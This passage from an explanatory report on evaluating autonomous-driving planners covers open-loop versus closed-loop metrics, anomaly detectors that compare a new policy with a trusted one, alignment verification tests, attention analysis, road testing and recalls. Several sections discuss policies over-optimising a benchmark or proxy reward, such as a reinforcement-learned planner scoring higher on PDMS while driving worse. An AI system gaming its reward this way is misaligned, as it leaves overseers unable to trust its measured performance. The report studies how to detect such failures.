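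The paper also describes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a policy violates most, much like the constrained training of Girgis and colleagues. The method produces several policies and picks one at random for each drive. Under the paper's assumptions, the average over these policies meets every training requirement, but an individual policy may not. It is still an open question how many training requirements a policy needs before it will meet new ones.

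### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Open-loop scores are easy to compute, so it matters how well they predict closed-loop driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an early test in which Codevilla and co-authors compared 45 models and found that even the best open-loop measures predicted closed-loop performance only loosely.

Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than the traditional measure, distance from the human path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between PDMS, one of the newer scores, and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. Distance from the human path had a correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop scores across seven planners, which is indistinguishable from chance.

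The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight planners, and its 95% range is roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the weakest planners, which do badly on both benchmarks. The correlation is only 0.6 among the five planners with the highest PDMS, and developers mostly need to choose between planners that good. The closed-loop scores also vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs, and most of the published figures come from a single run.

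The rankings differ most clearly for SafeDrive, which placed third of the eight planners on PDMS but fifth in closed-loop driving. It had the best scores for collisions, staying on the road and time margin. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower closed-loop ranking to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data fit that explanation poorly. Their version of the driving score reports slow driving separately, and two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive still beat it.

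Progress was the part of PDMS that correlated most with the closed-loop score, at 0.83, and collision avoidance correlated least, at 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which left little variation to correlate with the closed-loop score. The low correlation therefore does not mean that collisions matter less.

Results can change again when developers compare versions of a single planner. *iPad* (2025) reports tests of 20 checkpoints, copies of a planner saved at different points in training. Checkpoints with higher overall open-loop and progress scores tended to perform better in the closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, but those with higher collision and time-margin scores tended to perform worse. One possible reason is that other vehicles react in Bench2Drive but not in the open-loop test. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best open-loop collision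 score might therefore have picked one that drives worse.

*World Engine* (2026) compared seven versions of one planner, each trained differently after imitation. The closed-loop test used four-second scenes in which earlier models were likely to fail. A version succeeded if it neither collided nor left the road. The table shows five of the seven versions.

| Further training | Open-loop PDMS, rare scenes | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
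|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Replays of synthetic rare scenes | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive simulation of rare scenes | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score by 12 points without improving closed-loop success. Training in interactive simulation gave almost the same open-loop score but raised closed-loop success by 15 percentage points. Training on synthetic replays also raised success, but the car made much less progress, so measuring success alone would have missed its overly cautious driving.

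Across all seven versions, the rank correlation between closed-loop success and the open-loop score was 0.71 for rare scenes and 0.18 for common ones. Seven versions are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests developers should choose open-loop scenes where the planner is likely to fail.

NAVSIM's second version has stronger support. The validation by Cao and colleagues, described earlier, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 for two-stage scoring, which is almost the same as the figure from Wang and colleagues but comes from 83 planners instead of eight. Single-stage scoring reached about 0.84, so the synthetic follow-up scenes add some information. Neither correlation was measured specifically on policies trained against the score, and such training can weaken the correlation.

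### What happens on longer drives

Short tests miss errors that build up. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran planners trained for NAVSIM in closed-loop drives of different lengths. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the period a single plan covers.

DiffusionDrive v2, the version trained by reinforcement learning, has a higher benchmark score (PDMS) than the original. But in one comparison using closed-loop drives with reactive traffic, it scored 31.9 out of 100 while the original scored 45.3, and it completed 46% of the route compared with 60%. This result is consistent with over-optimisation of the benchmark, but the comparison does not isolate the cause. For example, the simulator's images differ from those in training, which may have affected one version more than the other.

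Zhao and colleagues separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of a mismatch in objectives. The mismatch arises because training scores each plan as if the car will follow it to the end, but in a closed loop the car follows only the first part before replanning. They could largely correct for the effect of the images, and they regard the mismatch as the main problem.

Their remedy leaves the planner's training unchanged. It adjusts the image features, rates plans with a new scorer that ignores anything beyond the planned period, and keeps the rest of the previous plan unless a new one scores higher. The original DiffusionDrive rose to 62.7 and the second version to 54.0. Keeping the previous plan might also have helped Qwen-Drive, which repeatedly postponed its planned slowdowns, although nobody has tested this.

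Closed-loop averages need the same scrutiny as open-loop ones because they can hide worse results in some scenes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) lists HUGSIM scores by difficulty for two versions of DrivoR. The version with an addition called SimScale averaged 38.1, against 35.7 for the other. It scored higher on medium scenes (50.3 against 34.6) but lower on easy, hard and extreme ones. On easy scenes, it scored 64.8 against 73.3.

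A simulator can also be least reliable in the situations that a misaligned policy is likely to reach. *World Engine* reports that its images deteriorate when the car moves far from the recorded path. If a planner cuts across a verge, its next plan depends partly on faulty images, so its recovery or crash in simulation may not match what would happen on a real road.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one score from real recordings with one from a reactive closed loop. The first uses real images, and the second tests the policy in situations its own actions create. Repeating the closed-loop test with another way of executing the plans, as Zhu and colleagues did, checks whether good results depend on a particular controller.

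### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Developers who already have a trusted policy can check where a new one behaves differently. Pan and colleagues proposed detectors that compare the probabilities the two policies assign to each action at each step, then combine the differences into a single anomaly score for the new policy.

The Hellinger distance can measure how much the two policies' action probabilities differ at each step. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the policies have no action in common. Suppose the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.1, and both otherwise keep their speed. The distance is √(1 − √(0.9 × 0.1) − √(0.1 × 0.9)), or about 0.63.

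How the detector combines distances across steps matters as much as how it measures them. If the policies differ by 0.63 at five steps out of 100 and agree at the rest, the average distance is about 0.03. A harmless policy that differs by 0.1 at every step has an average of 0.1, so a detector based on averages would rate it as more suspicious. A detector based on the range, the largest distance minus the smallest, would give 0.63 in the first case and 0 for the harmless policy.

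The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
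| Traffic merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The detectors based on averages were little better than guessing on the ontological error behind the blocked ramp. The range detector did better on that error but poorly on the scope error. A developer would not know in advance which flaw a new policy had, so they could not tell which detector to rely on.

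A suitable trusted policy may not exist either. If developers had one that drove well everywhere, they could release it and would have less need for the new one. The trusted policy is usually weaker than the new one, so improvements also look like anomalies. In one road test in *World Engine*, the older policy tried to accelerate when another car began to merge into the test vehicle's lane. The new policy adjusted its speed early in a similar situation. A detector that treated the older policy as correct would have flagged the safer response.

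Comparing two policies still helps developers choose which scenes to review. They can find the scenes where the policies differ most and have people judge which one drove better, without assuming either is right.

### A driving test with few questions

A human driving test covers a few situations and relies on the candidate behaving consistently in others. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) shows when a similar test could certify a robot.

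Suppose the tester's reward subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and c points for each metre a merge falls short of a safe gap, with c = 4. In one situation, merging ahead of a lorry saves 6 seconds but leaves the gap 2 metres short. Merging would lose 8 points for the gap but save 6 points of delay, so the tester would wait. A car that also waits must have a c above 3. In another situation, merging ahead saves 10 seconds with the same shortfall, so the tester would merge. A car that also merges must have a c below 5.

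A third situation might show that c is above 2, but the first answer already implies that. If every other situation the car could meet is redundant in this way, two correct answers prove that the car would always choose as the tester does. With more features, each answer rules out part of a larger space of possible weights, and the tester needs to ask only the questions that are not redundant.

The proof assumes that the car always chooses the best option under some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. A neural planner may satisfy neither assumption. It could answer both questions correctly and then merge badly in rain, because its behaviour in rain need not follow from the same two weights. For testers who can only watch what a policy does, Brown and co-authors offer heuristics instead of a guarantee, such as testing the situations where a wrong action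 would do the most harm.

The approach has been tested in simple grid worlds and a driving simulator. The driving experiment covered the case where the tester cannot write down a reward, so the test had to be built from preferences between pairs of drives. This is closer to how developers learn driving rewards, but it brings back the problems of human comparisons. The experiment also used only a few known features, so it is weak evidence about planners that work from camera images.

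### What attention weights can add

Many planners use attention, a mechanism that combines inputs using weights that add up to 100%. Researchers can read these weights at every step. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) examined whether the weights reflect the reward used in training.

Three policies shared the same design and training data but had different hand-written rewards. The basic reward penalised only collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second also rewarded progress along the route. The third added terms for comfort, speed limits and time to collision. The policies successfully completed between 96.7% and 97.5% of validation scenarios, so success rate barely distinguished them.

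The policies' attention differed much more. The policy with the second reward gave 33.5% of its attention to the planned route, and the policy with the third gave 16.4%, both averaged over 50 recorded scenarios. The basic policy gave the route 7.1%, but that figure is much less reliable because the researchers ran the policy on only three scenarios.

With the third reward, attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk of a collision. The correlation within a drive averaged 0.29 across the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to measure it. Pooling every moment from every drive gave a correlation of only 0.09, because drives differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. In a minority of scenarios, attention tended to fall as risk rose.

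The policy trained with the third reward gave other road users 5.6% of its attention, compared with 4.2% for the second, but it drove less safely. Eight of its 50 test drives ended early because it crashed or left the road, while none of the other policy's drives did. Attention weights can therefore suggest what to investigate, such as a policy that gives almost no attention to its route, but they cannot show that a policy is safe. Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied hand-written rewards, where they knew which inputs ought to matter. With a learned reward, developers would first have to work out which inputs those are.

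### From simulation to public roads

Developers usually move to public roads in stages, so that most failures happen where they do little harm. After its experiments on recorded scenes, *World Engine* tested a production system from Huawei in more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, using the car's onboard computer. In 643 scenarios where another vehicle cut in, further training reduced collisions by 45.5%. The researchers then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The older policy needed one intervention, and the further-trained policy needed none.

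The road result is encouraging but adds little statistical evidence. A policy that needed an intervention every 200 kilometres on average would complete such a test without any interventions 37% of the time. With no interventions in 200 kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one every 67 kilometres, at 95% confidence. The reward was also hand-written, so the test does not show how a policy trained on a learned reward would behave. Yang and colleagues add that road tests in different papers are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, routes and measures differ.

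Regulators also ask for several kinds of evidence. The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving systems centres on a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Track and road tests check the manufacturer's claims, and monitoring continues after release. Some authorities also control each stage of road testing. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use.

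In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, voluntary guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to develop them, testing, and monitoring in use. A developer could apply it to a reward model by recording where the labels came from, which behaviours they omit, and how the trained policy performed on measures outside the reward.

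A trajectory scorer is part of the vehicle, so a safety assessor can test it directly. When a reward model is used only in training and isn't installed in the vehicle, vehicle tests can still reveal the behaviour it produced, but the assessor needs the developer's training records to trace that behaviour back to the reward.

### What recalls can show

Recall notices describe unsafe behaviour and its remedy, but they often reveal little about training. Three American cases illustrate how different the causes can be:

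- In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose software could roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had built this in as a feature.
- In 2023, Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars after one hit a pedestrian whom another car had struck, and then dragged the person while pulling over. The recall concerned how the software responded after a collision.
- In 2024, Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an angle. The software had predicted the truck's movement incorrectly.

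None of these three recall notices lists a learned reward as the cause. Three cases cannot show whether a learned reward has ever contributed to a crash, particularly when public notices rarely describe how a company trained its planner.

The Tesla case also shows why odd behaviour is not enough to diagnose a reward fault. Engineers had deliberately allowed the cars to roll through stop signs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that many people do this, so a planner could also learn it by imitation. A reward that put too much weight on progress could have the same effect.

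To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the reward model, the policy and the sensor data from the incident. Scoring both the car's actions and a safer alternative with the reward model would show which received the higher reward. Developers can make this comparison possible by keeping the exact reward model and training settings for every policy they release.
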